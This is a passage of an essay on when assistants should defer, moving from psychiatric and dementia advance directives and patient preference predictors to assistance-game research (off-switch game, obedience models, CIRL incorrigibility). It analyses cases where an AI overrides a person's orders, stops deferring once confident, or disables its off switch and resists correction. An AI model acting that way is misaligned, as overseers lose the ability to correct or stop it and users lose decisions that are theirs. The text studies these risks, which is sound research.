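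Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, describe a 48-year-old former electrician they call P. He has had about twenty hospital admissions, and during one manic episode he lost his car and everything in his flat, including the bed. When an episode begins, he feels well and seems in control, so he usually doesn't meet the threshold for compulsory treatment until much of the damage is done. For three years he has asked doctors to detain him sooner, although he hates detention. He has also listed his warning signs, which include fast speech, irritability, "bible-bashing", going travelling and talking about philosophical questions.

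The dispute is over what should happen if P shows these signs but still has *capacity*, the ability to understand and make this particular decision. Gergel and Owen hold that anyone with capacity must be free to revoke a directive. Under their proposal, doctors would assess P's capacity when his warning signs appeared, and could treat him against his will only if he had lost it. Gergel and Owen cite a study in which 97% of people admitted to a psychiatric ward with mania had impaired capacity to decide about treatment. This is reassuring about patients already on the ward, but P wants doctors to act earlier, when they are most likely to find that he can still decide.

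Other writers treat irrevocability as essential to a self-binding directive. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* defines such a directive as one that people cannot revoke in the circumstances for which they wrote it. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* describes these contracts as applying when the patient is most likely still legally competent. Such a directive would give P the early start he wants, but it would also let doctors use a document signed a year earlier to detain a man who understands what is happening and refuses.

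The Netherlands has allowed self-binding directives since 2008, with heavy safeguards. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno, 2025) describes them. Someone must check that the person has capacity when they write the directive. It must state what would activate it, what care the person wants, how long compulsory treatment may last and when the directive expires. A judge must then authorise the treatment, and a second, independent psychiatrist must review the case. Gergel and Owen reported in 2015 that the safeguards were so complicated that hardly anyone had used the Dutch procedure.

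### Telling an assistant to refuse

P's case suggests that the traveller's Sunday instruction would be binding because they gave it when they were able to decide, it concerns their own life, and it identifies the later request it is meant to defeat. It should also have an expiry date. The resolution about sleep, by contrast, doesn't cover what the assistant should do if the traveller later asks for a dawn flight, so an assistant that inferred a Ulysses contract from it would be binding the traveller in a way they had never asked for.

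Revoking the instruction is harder to arrange. The traveller on Monday night is tired and eager to please, but has capacity by any legal standard, so on Gergel and Owen's principle they can change their mind. But if they only have to say so, the Sunday instruction is just a reminder. That may be all some people want. Others can decide on Sunday how a change of mind will work. For example, a change made before nine in the evening could take effect at once, and a later one at seven the next morning. The traveller can still revoke the instruction, and the assistant follows the procedure they chose for doing so. Holding a booking overnight would be paternalistic if the traveller had not agreed to it.

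The assistant should also release the traveller when something happens that the instruction wasn't meant to cover. If the ship had caught fire, Ulysses would have wanted the crew to untie him, though his order made no exception for fires. Similarly, if the traveller's mother is in hospital in the client's city, the 6 a.m. flight is not the kind they were worried about. Someone who is tempted may call every client visit an emergency, so the assistant should ask on Sunday which exceptions they want.

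None of this needs a judge as long as the traveller can still buy the ticket elsewhere, because the assistant's refusal then restricts them far less than a locked ward would. But if an assistant manages all of someone's money and they have told it to refuse withdrawals for a year, that instruction needs safeguards closer to the Dutch conditions, including another person who can review it.

### Margo

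P recovers from each episode and can tell his doctors whether they did the right thing, but people with dementia don't get that chance. *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients* (Bae, 2018) retells the best-known case, from *Life's Dominion* (1993) by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. A medical student met Margo, a woman with advanced dementia, and described her as "one of the happiest people I have known". Dworkin asks readers to imagine that Margo, while well, had signed a document refusing all treatment except palliative care if she developed dementia. Suppose she now catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

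According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, the usual legal approach is to follow the patient's directive if there is one. Without a directive, whoever decides should use *substituted judgment*, choosing what the patient would have chosen. They should base the decision on the patient's *best interests* only if they know too little about the patient to do that. On this approach, Margo's doctors should withhold the antibiotics.

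Dworkin agreed. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying music, from critical interests in the things one cares about turning out as one wants. Critical interests are close to what this reference calls deep values, and they can be satisfied or frustrated without the person noticing. If a sailor loved a wooden boat, for example, it makes sense to preserve it for his sake after he dies. Margo's wish not to end her life in dementia is a critical interest, and Dworkin thought it was still hers even though she had forgotten it. He also thought she could no longer replace it, because she had lost the ability to act from conviction or a sense of who she was.

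The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected that treatment can only affect the present and the future, so whoever decides should attend to the patient in front of them. The example of the sailor's boat partly answers this, since people do sometimes act for the sake of past wishes. But honouring Margo's directive, unlike preserving a boat, would end a contented woman's life. Dresser also suggested that dementia might change someone so much that the patient is no longer the person who signed the directive, so it would have no authority over her. But if Margo were literally a new person, she would also have no claim on the old Margo's savings, and nobody thinks the nursing home should stop her payments.

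The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, objects that Dworkin's idea of autonomy combines the ability to have values with the ability to act on them. Someone in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may still care about family or helping others, but be too confused to work out how to act on those values. Jaworska thinks that this person's present values should govern, and that other people should supply the practical reasoning. Supplying that reasoning is an attractive job for an assistant with a value model, provided the model covers what the person cares about now.

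Jaworska's argument applies less clearly to Margo, whose dementia is advanced and who may enjoy things without valuing them. Seana Shiffrin, who based her account of paternalism on respect for other people's authority, requires less. She holds that a person who can still make choices and control what happens to them has a will that deserves protection. In unpublished work, Jaworska has also argued that some patients who no longer value anything should live despite an earlier refusal, because a few years of dementia do limited damage to the story of a good life, while the present patient would lose everything by dying.

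Margo's directive also rests on much less experience than P's. He has been manic about twenty times, while she had never had dementia when she made hers. How much this matters depends on her reasons. If she refused treatment because she expected to be miserable, she was wrong, and her happiness undermines the directive. But her happiness doesn't weaken it if she thought such a life would be degrading however much she enjoyed it. An assistant helping someone write a directive can find out which reason they have by asking what they would want if they turned out to be happy. A directive that answers this has a much better claim to be followed.

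### Unwise decisions and lost capacity

In the United States, the test for when lawyers may stop taking a client's instructions at face value is the American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.14, which *Ethics and the Alzheimer's Client* reprints. A lawyer whose client has diminished capacity must keep up a normal relationship with them as far as reasonably possible. The lawyer may take protective action, such as asking a court to appoint a guardian, only if the client is also at risk of substantial harm and cannot adequately act in their own interest. (The rule also covers minors, for whom AI developers have their own rules.) Even when protective action is allowed, according to the text from the Nebraska Judicial Branch, the lawyer may reveal only as much about the client as protecting them requires.

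*Maryland's Major Rethinking of Model Rule 1.14* criticizes the rule as unclear about when lawyers are justified in acting. Guidance from NAELA, an American association of elder-law attorneys, is more specific about what to do. It advises lawyers to choose the least restrictive measure that will work and, if possible, one that reflects the client's own wishes and values. A cooling-off period or a talk with the family may make a court case unnecessary.

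In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults have capacity until someone shows otherwise. People lack capacity for a particular decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a choice. An unwise decision alone does not prove that someone lacks capacity. Without that rule, a doctor could treat disagreement as evidence of incapacity, and Bob would lose his right to refuse a feeding tube he plainly needed because he had refused it.

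An assistant with a value model could easily mistake a changed mind for lost capacity. If a request conflicts with everything the model predicts, the assistant may conclude that the person isn't themselves, when the model is at least as likely to be out of date. Distinguishing a changed mind from lost capacity also limits soft paternalism, since it keeps a helper from calling a choice involuntary just because it is bad.

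But one of P's warning signs is going travelling, so an assistant that books his trips might notice an episode before his doctors do. If P has asked it to message his daughter when he orders several one-way tickets in a night, it should. Without such an instruction, it has only a suspicion and no way to assess him. Many people who aren't ill talk fast about philosophy and go abroad. It can ask him whether he wants to wait a day, or suggest fares he can cancel. Contacting his family without his knowledge would need much stronger grounds, such as an immediate danger to his life.

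### "Best interests" and Article 12

When someone lacks capacity, the Mental Capacity Act requires other people to act in their best interests. To determine what those are, the decision-maker must consider the person's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. A valid advance refusal of treatment binds doctors, although Gergel and Owen point out that mental health law can override it.

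Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with everyone else, and requires safeguards that respect their "rights, will and preferences". In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention concluded that this rules out deciding for people based on their best interests. If serious efforts fail to establish what someone wants, those supporting them should act on the "best interpretation" of their will and preferences. The committee also rejects findings of impaired capacity and wants governments to abolish involuntary treatment.

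Gloeckler and colleagues describe an inequality that makes this position attractive. In Switzerland, people can sign an advance refusal of medical treatment that binds doctors even if it shortens their lives. But if they are involuntarily committed to psychiatric care, doctors need only take their advance refusal of psychiatric treatment "into account". German law gives both refusals the same force, so a legal system can function without the distinction.

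But a best interpretation of P's will has to choose between what he says when well and what he says when manic. If doctors are never allowed to find that mania has impaired his capacity, they lose the most obvious reason for preferring what he says when well. In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) surveyed people in P's position through a British charity's mailing list. Of 932 respondents with bipolar disorder, 77% liked the idea of a self-binding statement. Of the 565 who gave usable reasons, 463 were in favour, and 89% of those 463 said that illness distorts their thinking.

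Only about 6% of the mailing list completed the survey, so the share in favour among all people with the condition could be quite different. Of the 65 people who gave reasons for rejecting the idea, 26 said that their thinking when unwell was valid. Still, the survey shows that some patients want compulsory treatment for themselves. A sensible reading of Article 12 would let people like P bind themselves without imposing this on anyone else.

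For an unconscious patient, the committee's standard comes close to requiring a value model, because it calls for an interpretation of that particular person. A "best interests" standard, by contrast, can become a judgment about what most people would want. Experiments can test how well anyone can make such an interpretation of a particular person.

### How well relatives guess

The law mostly turns to relatives, on the assumption that they know what the patient would have chosen. To test this, researchers ask people who can still speak for themselves what treatment they would want in a hypothetical case, and ask a relative to guess their answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies, with 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of people and 19,526 paired answers. The relatives were right 68% of the time. According to *Prediction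 of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, they did no better if the patient had picked them for the role, or if the two had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

Studies of dementia and related conditions have found similar results. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports that relatives guessed patients' wishes with a median accuracy of 71%, though results ranged from 33% to 100%. In a few of these studies, relatives guessed better after hearing the patient talk about their values, so conversation may help if it covers the right things.

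Even these percentages overstate how well relatives know patients' wishes, because some questions are easy. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* tested 200 pairs of patients and relatives on hypothetical strokes. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, the relatives predicted the patient's choice correctly 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, and the relatives identified only one of the five who didn't. A stranger who answered "yes" every time would have scored 97.5%. Patients with unusual wishes most need someone who knows them, but they have little effect on average accuracy.

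Relatives may also tend to err in one direction. In *End-of-life care values and treatment preferences among Japanese breast cancer patients*, a study of 218 patients, 52% of family members prioritized longer life, compared with 37% of patients. The patients cared more about independence and not being a burden.

### Patient preference predictors

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor*. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, researchers would survey many people about their backgrounds, attitudes and treatment choices. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what a given patient would want. Critics replied that this would be disrespectful even if it were accurate. If a hospital withheld a ventilator from an 80-year-old widower because most widowers his age would refuse one, it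 would be acting on facts about widowers, though he may have had reasons of his own.

The personalised version, which Brian Earp and others proposed in 2024, is meant to answer that objection. It would be a language model fine-tuned on a person's own emails, health records, interviews and perhaps social media posts. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend it against its critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, but acknowledge that they have not finished a detailed prototype. They want it to advise relatives and doctors, who would still decide.

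*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* objects that if someone's emails contain good evidence of what they wanted, people can read the emails, which give more context than a model's prediction. If the emails don't contain such evidence, the model has little to personalise from. An example from Earp and colleagues somewhat supports this objection. Their imagined predictor cites an email in which John told a friend that he would never want to live in a state like the one the friend's father was in after a stroke. That email is useful to John's family whether or not the model predicts well, so a search tool would have served them as well. A predictor would be worth using only where the evidence consists of so many small hints that no relative could read and weigh them all in a night.

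The first working predictor, in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), used ordinary machine learning rather than a language model. Two critics of the personalised proposal, Starke and Jox, were among its developers. The team used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict who would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic facts, a second used the kind of data found in health records, and a third used more information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, but even the best, at 70.6%, was wrong for about three people in ten.

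The headline figure in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) overstates how well a language model predicted people's choices. Fifteen people told an agent built on GPT-4o about their values, then chose for or against resuscitation in five scenarios. After each choice they saw the agent's recommendation and its reasons, and they agreed with it in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7%. In nine of those cases, however, they had just chosen the opposite, so the agent matched their actual choices in only 56 cases, or 75%. Guessing the group's most common answer to each scenario would have matched 53, although the guesser would need to know those answers beforehand.

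Those nine changes of mind may have been improvements, since the agent's reasons could have reminded people of something they cared about. People may also have agreed out of politeness, or because they weren't sure and the explanation was fluent. Either way, an unconscious patient can't be persuaded by the agent's reasons, so 75% is the figure that matters for a proxy.

Studies disagree on whether language models can learn to predict a person's choices from examples. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4 sample answers from 50 synthetic cancer patients, and it correctly predicted 70.5% of their other choices. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* reported 80% accuracy for GPT-4 after five examples, using 605 synthetic kidney patients. But synthetic patients are drawn from statistical models of real answers, so their choices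 are probably more regular than real people's. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) examined moral choices about who should receive a transplant and found that showing language models 20 of a person's decisions brought little or no systematic improvement. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions correctly predicted 82% of the rest when people had to pick one side, so the examples held enough information but the language models failed to use it.

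Earp and colleagues base their hopes on a study that simulated 1,052 people from two-hour interviews. The simulations matched people's survey answers about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. That is impressive, but people did not repeat all their own answers, so the simulations got fewer than 85% right. Language models also tend to make simulated people too alike. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) found that simulated respondents to a questionnaire on distrust of the health system avoided extreme answers and varied less than real ones. Such a model would tend to understate the distrust of someone who distrusts doctors enough to refuse all treatment.

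Even a perfect record of a person's past wishes can become outdated. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which roughly 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. Relatives also may not want to hand the decision over. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made such decisions for someone else supported using a predictor, but a common view was that the surrogate, not the patient's preferences, should determine the treatment. The project at the National University of Singapore has since moved towards helping people who can still choose for themselves. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a "patient co-pilot" that shows which values lie behind each recommendation and where they conflict, which gives patients a chance to correct the reasoning.

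### Missing decisions and unwelcome ones

A predictor can't override a patient who is unconscious and left no instructions, because there is no decision to override. It estimates what the patient would have decided, and being right 70% of the time is a good reason to consult it instead of a relative who is right less often. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question of what the patient would have decided from the moral claim that others should then do it. Earp and colleagues want their predictor to find the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if the patient would have refused it. Their example is someone who needs intravenous drugs but was always too frightened of needles to consent.

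Giving the drugs seems right, if only because an unconscious patient won't be frightened. But the same principle would justify overriding any refusal that a model's designers attribute to irrational fear or weakness of will. The predictor would then replace the decision the patient would have made with a better one, and the patient's incapacity would matter only because it leaves them unable to object.

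If P's doctors treat him after he has lost capacity, they carry out his own earlier decision. If they treat him while he still has capacity and is refusing, they replace his present decision with an earlier one. His signature makes that easier to forgive, but they are still overriding him. Margo's doctors would override her earlier decision by giving her antibiotics. Withholding them would carry out that decision, but if Shiffrin is right, it might also override Margo as she is now, because she can still want things.

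If the traveller really did decide on Sunday that the assistant should refuse them on Monday night, refusing carries out that decision, as long as the assistant lets them reverse it in the way they chose. If the assistant only predicts that they would have wanted to be refused, it is treating them as though they were unconscious, when they are awake and could answer a message.

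## When a machine should follow an order it thinks mistaken

An assistant that predicts the traveller's answer instead of asking risks being wrong. Computer scientists have worked out when that risk is worth taking, using small mathematical models called assistance games. In these games, a person and a machine share the aim of satisfying the person's preferences, but only the person knows what those preferences are. The models leave out most of what happens between people and their assistants, but they let anyone check which assumptions an argument for or against obedience depends on.

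### Orders as evidence

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always follows orders with one that uses the orders to work out what the person wants. "Robot" here means any autonomous system, including a travel assistant. At each step the person orders an action, and the robot carries out either that action or a different one. The robot can see each action's features, such as a flight's price, its departure time and whether it leaves room for breakfast at home, but not the weight the person gives each feature. The reward from an action is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights.

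People sometimes give the wrong order. In the model, the chance that someone orders an action is proportional to exp(reward/β), where β measures how erratic they are. They almost always order the best action when β is close to 0, and choose nearly at random when it is very large. The more reward a mistake would lose, the less likely they are to make it. For example, if β is 2 and a traveller is choosing between two flights, one at 6 a.m. and one at 8:30, they will order the 6 a.m. about 27% of the time when the 8:30 is better by 2 points, but only about 5% of the time when it is better by 6.

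The robot can infer the weights from the orders by Bayes' rule. Suppose the 8:30 flight is better by 2 points for half of travellers and worse by 2 points for the other half. Each order then multiplies the odds that the chosen flight is better for the traveller by e, or about 2.7. A traveller who meets this choice four times orders the 8:30 three times and then the 6 a.m. The robot treats today's order as a fourth piece of evidence, which the first three outweigh. The odds are now e², or about 7.4 to 1, that the 8:30 is better for this traveller, so the robot books the 8:30.

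Milli and colleagues define *obedience* as the probability that the robot does what the person ordered. The *autonomy advantage* is how much more reward the person can expect from the robot's choice than from the action they ordered. A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, so a robot can gain an advantage only by sometimes disobeying.

The main theorem concerns a robot that always picks the action with the highest expected reward, given all the orders so far. At every step, this robot does at least as well in expectation as one that blindly obeys, because it can always take the ordered action when it expects nothing better. It obeys every order only if the person never makes a mistake. Otherwise, as it learns, its obedience falls to the share of orders that really are best. Erratic people gain most from such a robot in the end, but it takes longer to learn from them because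 their orders carry less information.

The theorem requires the robot to have the right list of features, the right starting probabilities for the weights and the right account of how people err. In the simplified version that Milli and colleagues analyse, each decision is also independent of the next, and the reward depends on what happens, not on who chose it.

They then simulated the model with ten possible actions, ten features and β set to 2, drawing the features and weights at random. The simulated robot acted on whichever weights made the past orders most likely (the maximum likelihood estimate), which required less computation than the theorem's method. It still beat the obedient robot and approached the largest possible advantage. This method is also more robust, because a wrong belief about β doesn't change what the robot does, whereas it can cause errors in the theoretically best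 method.

### The colleague on the seven o'clock flight

When Milli and colleagues removed features from the robot's model, the robot became less obedient than it should have been, and its advantage could turn negative, which they call "rebellion regret". Adding irrelevant features did much less harm. The robot became more obedient and still reached the full advantage eventually.

An assistant can misjudge a sound order as a mistake when its model leaves out a feature the person cares about. Suppose flights leave at 6, 7 and 8, each costing $50 more than the one before, and a traveller orders the 7 o'clock because a colleague is on it. The assistant's model contains only price and departure time. The 8 o'clock is best if an extra hour at home is worth more than $50 to the traveller, and the 6 o'clock is best if it is worth less. No weights make the 7 o'clock the single best choice, so the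 assistant will treat the order as a mistake however often the traveller repeats it.

An order that no weights on the robot's features can explain is a sign that its model of the person's values is incomplete, and Milli and colleagues built a test on this. The robot obeys the first ten orders, then checks whether it would have followed each one if it had seen no others. A robot using the maximum likelihood method follows any first order that some set of weights could explain. If it would have refused more than a few of the ten, it probably lacks a feature, and it keeps obeying permanently. Otherwise it starts to use its own judgment. In the simulations, the test improved the results of robots with missing features and did not harm those with complete models.

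An assistant can learn about a concern that comes up every week from ten orders, but not about the child's birthday or a concern that the traveller acquires next year. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until then. For a personal assistant, that period could last indefinitely, since people keep finding new things to care about.

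### Letting the person decide

Milli's robot can only obey or disobey. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that can consult the person. It has a plan worth U to the person, who alone knows whether U is positive or negative. The robot can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

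A rational person allows the plan when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. By waiting, the robot keeps the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with 0. Waiting is therefore never worse in expectation than acting, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could have either sign. This holds even when the robot is nearly sure that the plan is good, so it has no reason to disable its off switch.

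*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates the argument with a numerical example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice, and its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, Rob is 90% sure she would like the hotel, and booking is worth 40 while asking is worth 40.5.

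That narrow margin disappears if Alice's answers are even slightly unreliable, as they might be if she mishears the question or deceives herself about what she can afford. Neth calculates that this more confident Rob does better to book without asking if more than about 1.2% of her answers are misleading. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a clearer case, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has the right destination, the toddler has poor judgment, and giving the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible.

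They also give a formula for the cases in between. Suppose the robot's estimate of U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The benefit of waiting, compared with the robot's next best option, is then

σ² × S − |μ| × C

where C is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. S is the average rise in the chance of approval for each extra point that the plan is worth, so it measures how well the person tells good plans from bad. An uncertain robot with a discerning person should wait, and a confident robot with an erratic one should not. Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then have no idea which plan to propose.

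In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that when a person reasons imperfectly, a robot will remain under their supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what they want. Many machine-learning systems produce a single best guess without representing their uncertainty, which according to the paper rules out reliable deference to ordinary people. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* tests three other assumptions of the original result: that the game is played once, that the person is rational, and that their feedback is no burden to give. Small changes to these assumptions can produce a robot that resists correction.

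### The 6 a.m. flight in numbers

Suppose the traveller has asked for the 6 a.m. and the value model favours the 8:30. Booking the 6 a.m. as asked scores 0. Booking the 8:30 without asking scores +10 if the model is right and −20 if it is wrong. Asking first costs 1, for the interruption, and always leads to the right choice. If p is the probability that the model is right, the expected scores are:

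- complying: 0
- overriding: 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20
- asking: 10p − 1

Overriding is better than complying when p is above two-thirds, but it is better than asking only when 30p − 20 > 10p − 1, which means p is above 0.95.

The +10 doesn't affect that last threshold, because asking secures the gain as well. An assistant therefore can't justify skipping the question by pointing out how much better the 8:30 would be. Overriding saves only the trouble of asking, and it risks the loss. The threshold is therefore 1 minus the ratio of the trouble of asking to the loss from a wrong override, or 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. If a wrong guess could lose the client, a loss of 100, the threshold rises to 0.99.

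The calculation depends on the true value of p, but an assistant has only its own confidence. An assistant that is 97% confident expects 9.1 from overriding and 8.7 from asking, so it overrides. If it is right in only 80% of the cases where it disagrees with the traveller, overriding actually averages 4 and asking 7. In the earlier example, a model that was right 95% of the time overall was right in only 68% of its disagreements with the traveller.

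Travellers also give wrong answers. If one answer in ten is wrong, asking yields +10 in 90% of the cases where the model is right and −20 in 10% of the cases where it is wrong. The score for asking falls to 9p − 2(1 − p) − 1, or 11p − 3, and the threshold for overriding falls to 17/19, or about 0.89.

| True chance that the model is right | Override | Ask, answers always right | Ask, one answer in ten wrong |
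|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 0.4 | 5.8 | 4.5 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 7.0 | 5.8 |
| 90% | 7.0 | 8.0 | 6.9 |
| 97% | 9.1 | 8.7 | 7.7 |

The last column assumes that the assistant follows the traveller's answer. An assistant could instead ask, hear "no, the 6 a.m.", and treat the reply only as evidence. If it began 97% confident in the 8:30 and expects one answer in ten to be wrong, it is still 78% confident after the "no". That is above two-thirds, so it books the 8:30 anyway. Neth makes the same point about Rob. A machine can value information about what someone wants and still not defer to them, because deferring means giving up the option of ignoring the answer.

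The example also takes for granted that the traveller knows enough to answer well. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption. In one of their examples, a person wants some files deleted and knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system. The assistant doesn't know this, but it knows whether its code was written for the old system or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it scores 0:

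| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the person does best by approving on the new system and refusing on the old one, which averages (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If it runs old code at once and asks only about new code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Acting without permission can therefore be the best policy even when the person is perfectly rational.

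But the result depends on the assistant not telling the person which code it has. If it did, the person would approve only the two matching combinations and average (3 + 5)/4 = 2, which is better than either policy. Garber and colleagues prove that when one side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. Partial communication is less dependable and sometimes makes the best policy less deferential. So an assistant that doubts a request for a 6 a.m. flight should tell the person that there is an 8:30 and when it lands, rather than just ask "Are you sure about the 6 a.m.?"

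### Deference that wears off

So far the robot has deferred because it had something to learn. In the off-switch game, its incentive to defer shrinks towards zero as its uncertainty does. AI safety researchers call this problem *fully updated deference*. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as an objection from Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to the research programme at Russell's centre in Berkeley.

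If a robot defers only because the person knows something it doesn't, it would do better to learn that by watching the person and reading what they write, and then act alone. Once it has learned all it can, it gains nothing by deferring. A sufficiently capable robot could foresee this, and it might resist being switched off even while it is still uncertain, because being switched off would stop it from acting on what it was going to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede a version of this point. In their game the person's decision is the only source of information, and they note that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide.

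A defender of assistance games can fairly reply that little is lost when a robot stops deferring, provided it has learned the person's preferences correctly. But a robot can become certain and still be wrong if the truth was never among the possibilities it considered. With more data, the assistant would only become more certain of how the traveller trades price against sleep, and it would still not account for the colleague on the 7 o'clock flight. Neth raises the same difficulty about the robot's starting probabilities. Making the robot uncertain was supposed to spare designers from having to specify people's preferences correctly, but specifying the right starting probabilities is presumably just as hard.

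With a travel assistant, this would happen without any drama. In the first month, the assistant asks about every early flight. By the sixth, its confidence has passed 95% and it has stopped asking. It might stop sooner if it builds its value model by watching how the traveller uses a computer. The traveller may be glad not to be asked, but they can't tell whether the assistant stopped because it has an accurate model of their values or because it is confident but wrong.

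### Faults the machine can't detect

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens if the programmers have made an error. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an early name for assistance games.) In one example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on the person's preferences. There is also a one-in-ten chance that a sign error in the machine's scoring makes it count the −50 as +54.

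A faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the person says, because under its scoring both 2 and 54 are better than 1. In one game in twenty, the machine is faulty and the risky action is a disaster. Averaged over all games, the person loses 2.5 points to these disasters, which the other games can't make up because the person never gains more than 2 in any of them. Adding an off switch changes nothing, because the faulty machine's scoring gives it no reason to obey. The person's orders can only teach it which preferences they have, and the error is in how it scores those preferences.

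Carey then tried several repairs. If the programmers hard-code the machine to stop when told, the person can order the safe action first and then order it to stop. A sound machine has already gained them 1 point by then, and a faulty one stops before it does any harm, so the average is 0.9. This fails if the machine can avoid the situation in which the switch works. Giving the machine a large reward for shutting down makes even sound machines shut down, so they accomplish nothing. Giving it exactly the reward it would have received by continuing works if avoiding the switch slightly lowers its reward, but fails if avoiding the switch slightly raises it.

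Carey also showed that a machine can pass Milli's test and still act badly. A machine that represents a good action and a bad one as the same action could watch a person choose the good one ten times, predict every choice correctly, pass the test and then perform the bad one for ever. For example, an assistant that stored both Heathrow and Gatwick as "London" could predict all ten of a traveller's bookings and send them to the wrong airport on the eleventh.

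A machine that starts out too confident about what a person wants can act against their wishes even without a programming error. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a game in which a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to one of two shapes. At one point, the shape the person wants needs a block at the side, while the other shape can take its next block at the side or on top. The person puts a block at the side. A standard robot treats this as weak evidence, because someone building the other shape would have done the same half the time. If the robot gave the right shape probability b beforehand, that probability can rise to at most 2b/(1 + b). Starting from 0.3, it reaches only 0.46, so the robot finishes the wrong shape. It would also have done so if the person had put the block on top. Once the robot is more than two-thirds sure of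 the wrong shape, the person has no move that will stop it.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac fix this by having the robot assume that people choose their moves partly to be understood. Someone who wanted the other shape would have made that clear by putting the block on top, so a block at the side must mean the first shape. In the class of games they study, one move is then enough to correct the robot, however wrong its initial belief was. A traveller who replies "no, the 6 a.m." is also trying to be understood, so an assistant that treats the reply as one more noisy choice, like last month's bookings, misses most of what it means.

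### Who decides makes no difference to the score

In the off-switch game, a good plan is worth U whether the person approved it or the robot acted alone, so consulting the person is useful only for the information it produces. The payoffs don't account for a traveller who would be furious to learn that an assistant had been correcting their bookings for a year, or for the idea that some decisions are a person's own to make. In Groll's terms, the best robot treats every order as the doctor treats Carl's wishes, weighing it with everything else, even when the person giving it is as competent as Bob.

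An order also grants authority, which evidence of a person's wants can't do. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theory of how AI systems should take initiative, objects that "a mandate is not only an inferred preference". A traveller who says "book the 6 a.m." reveals something about what they want and also authorises a purchase. If it is late and a client has just rung, the words may be poor evidence of the traveller's deep values, but they still authorise the purchase. A model that records only the evidence can't represent the difference between a traveller who ordered the 8:30 and one who would merely have liked it.

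A person may also have no definite preferences for the robot to discover. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that assistance games allow for uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but assume that the person has one. If some values can't be compared, the function that the robot is trying to estimate doesn't exist. Infante and colleagues raised the same worry about the economists' inner rational agent.

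Benavoli and colleagues show that someone choosing between two options they can't compare may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A machine that assumes the person has a complete ranking would treat this as irrational. In the flight example, believing that the traveller errs one time in ten was enough to lower the threshold for overriding from 0.95 to 0.89. A traveller torn between a client and a child would look like someone who makes mistakes, so the assistant would override them more readily in the decisions where, on Raz's account, choosing for oneself matters most. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people answer that neither option is better. That would help, as long as the assistant doesn't take the answer as permission to choose for the traveller.

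### A price on overriding

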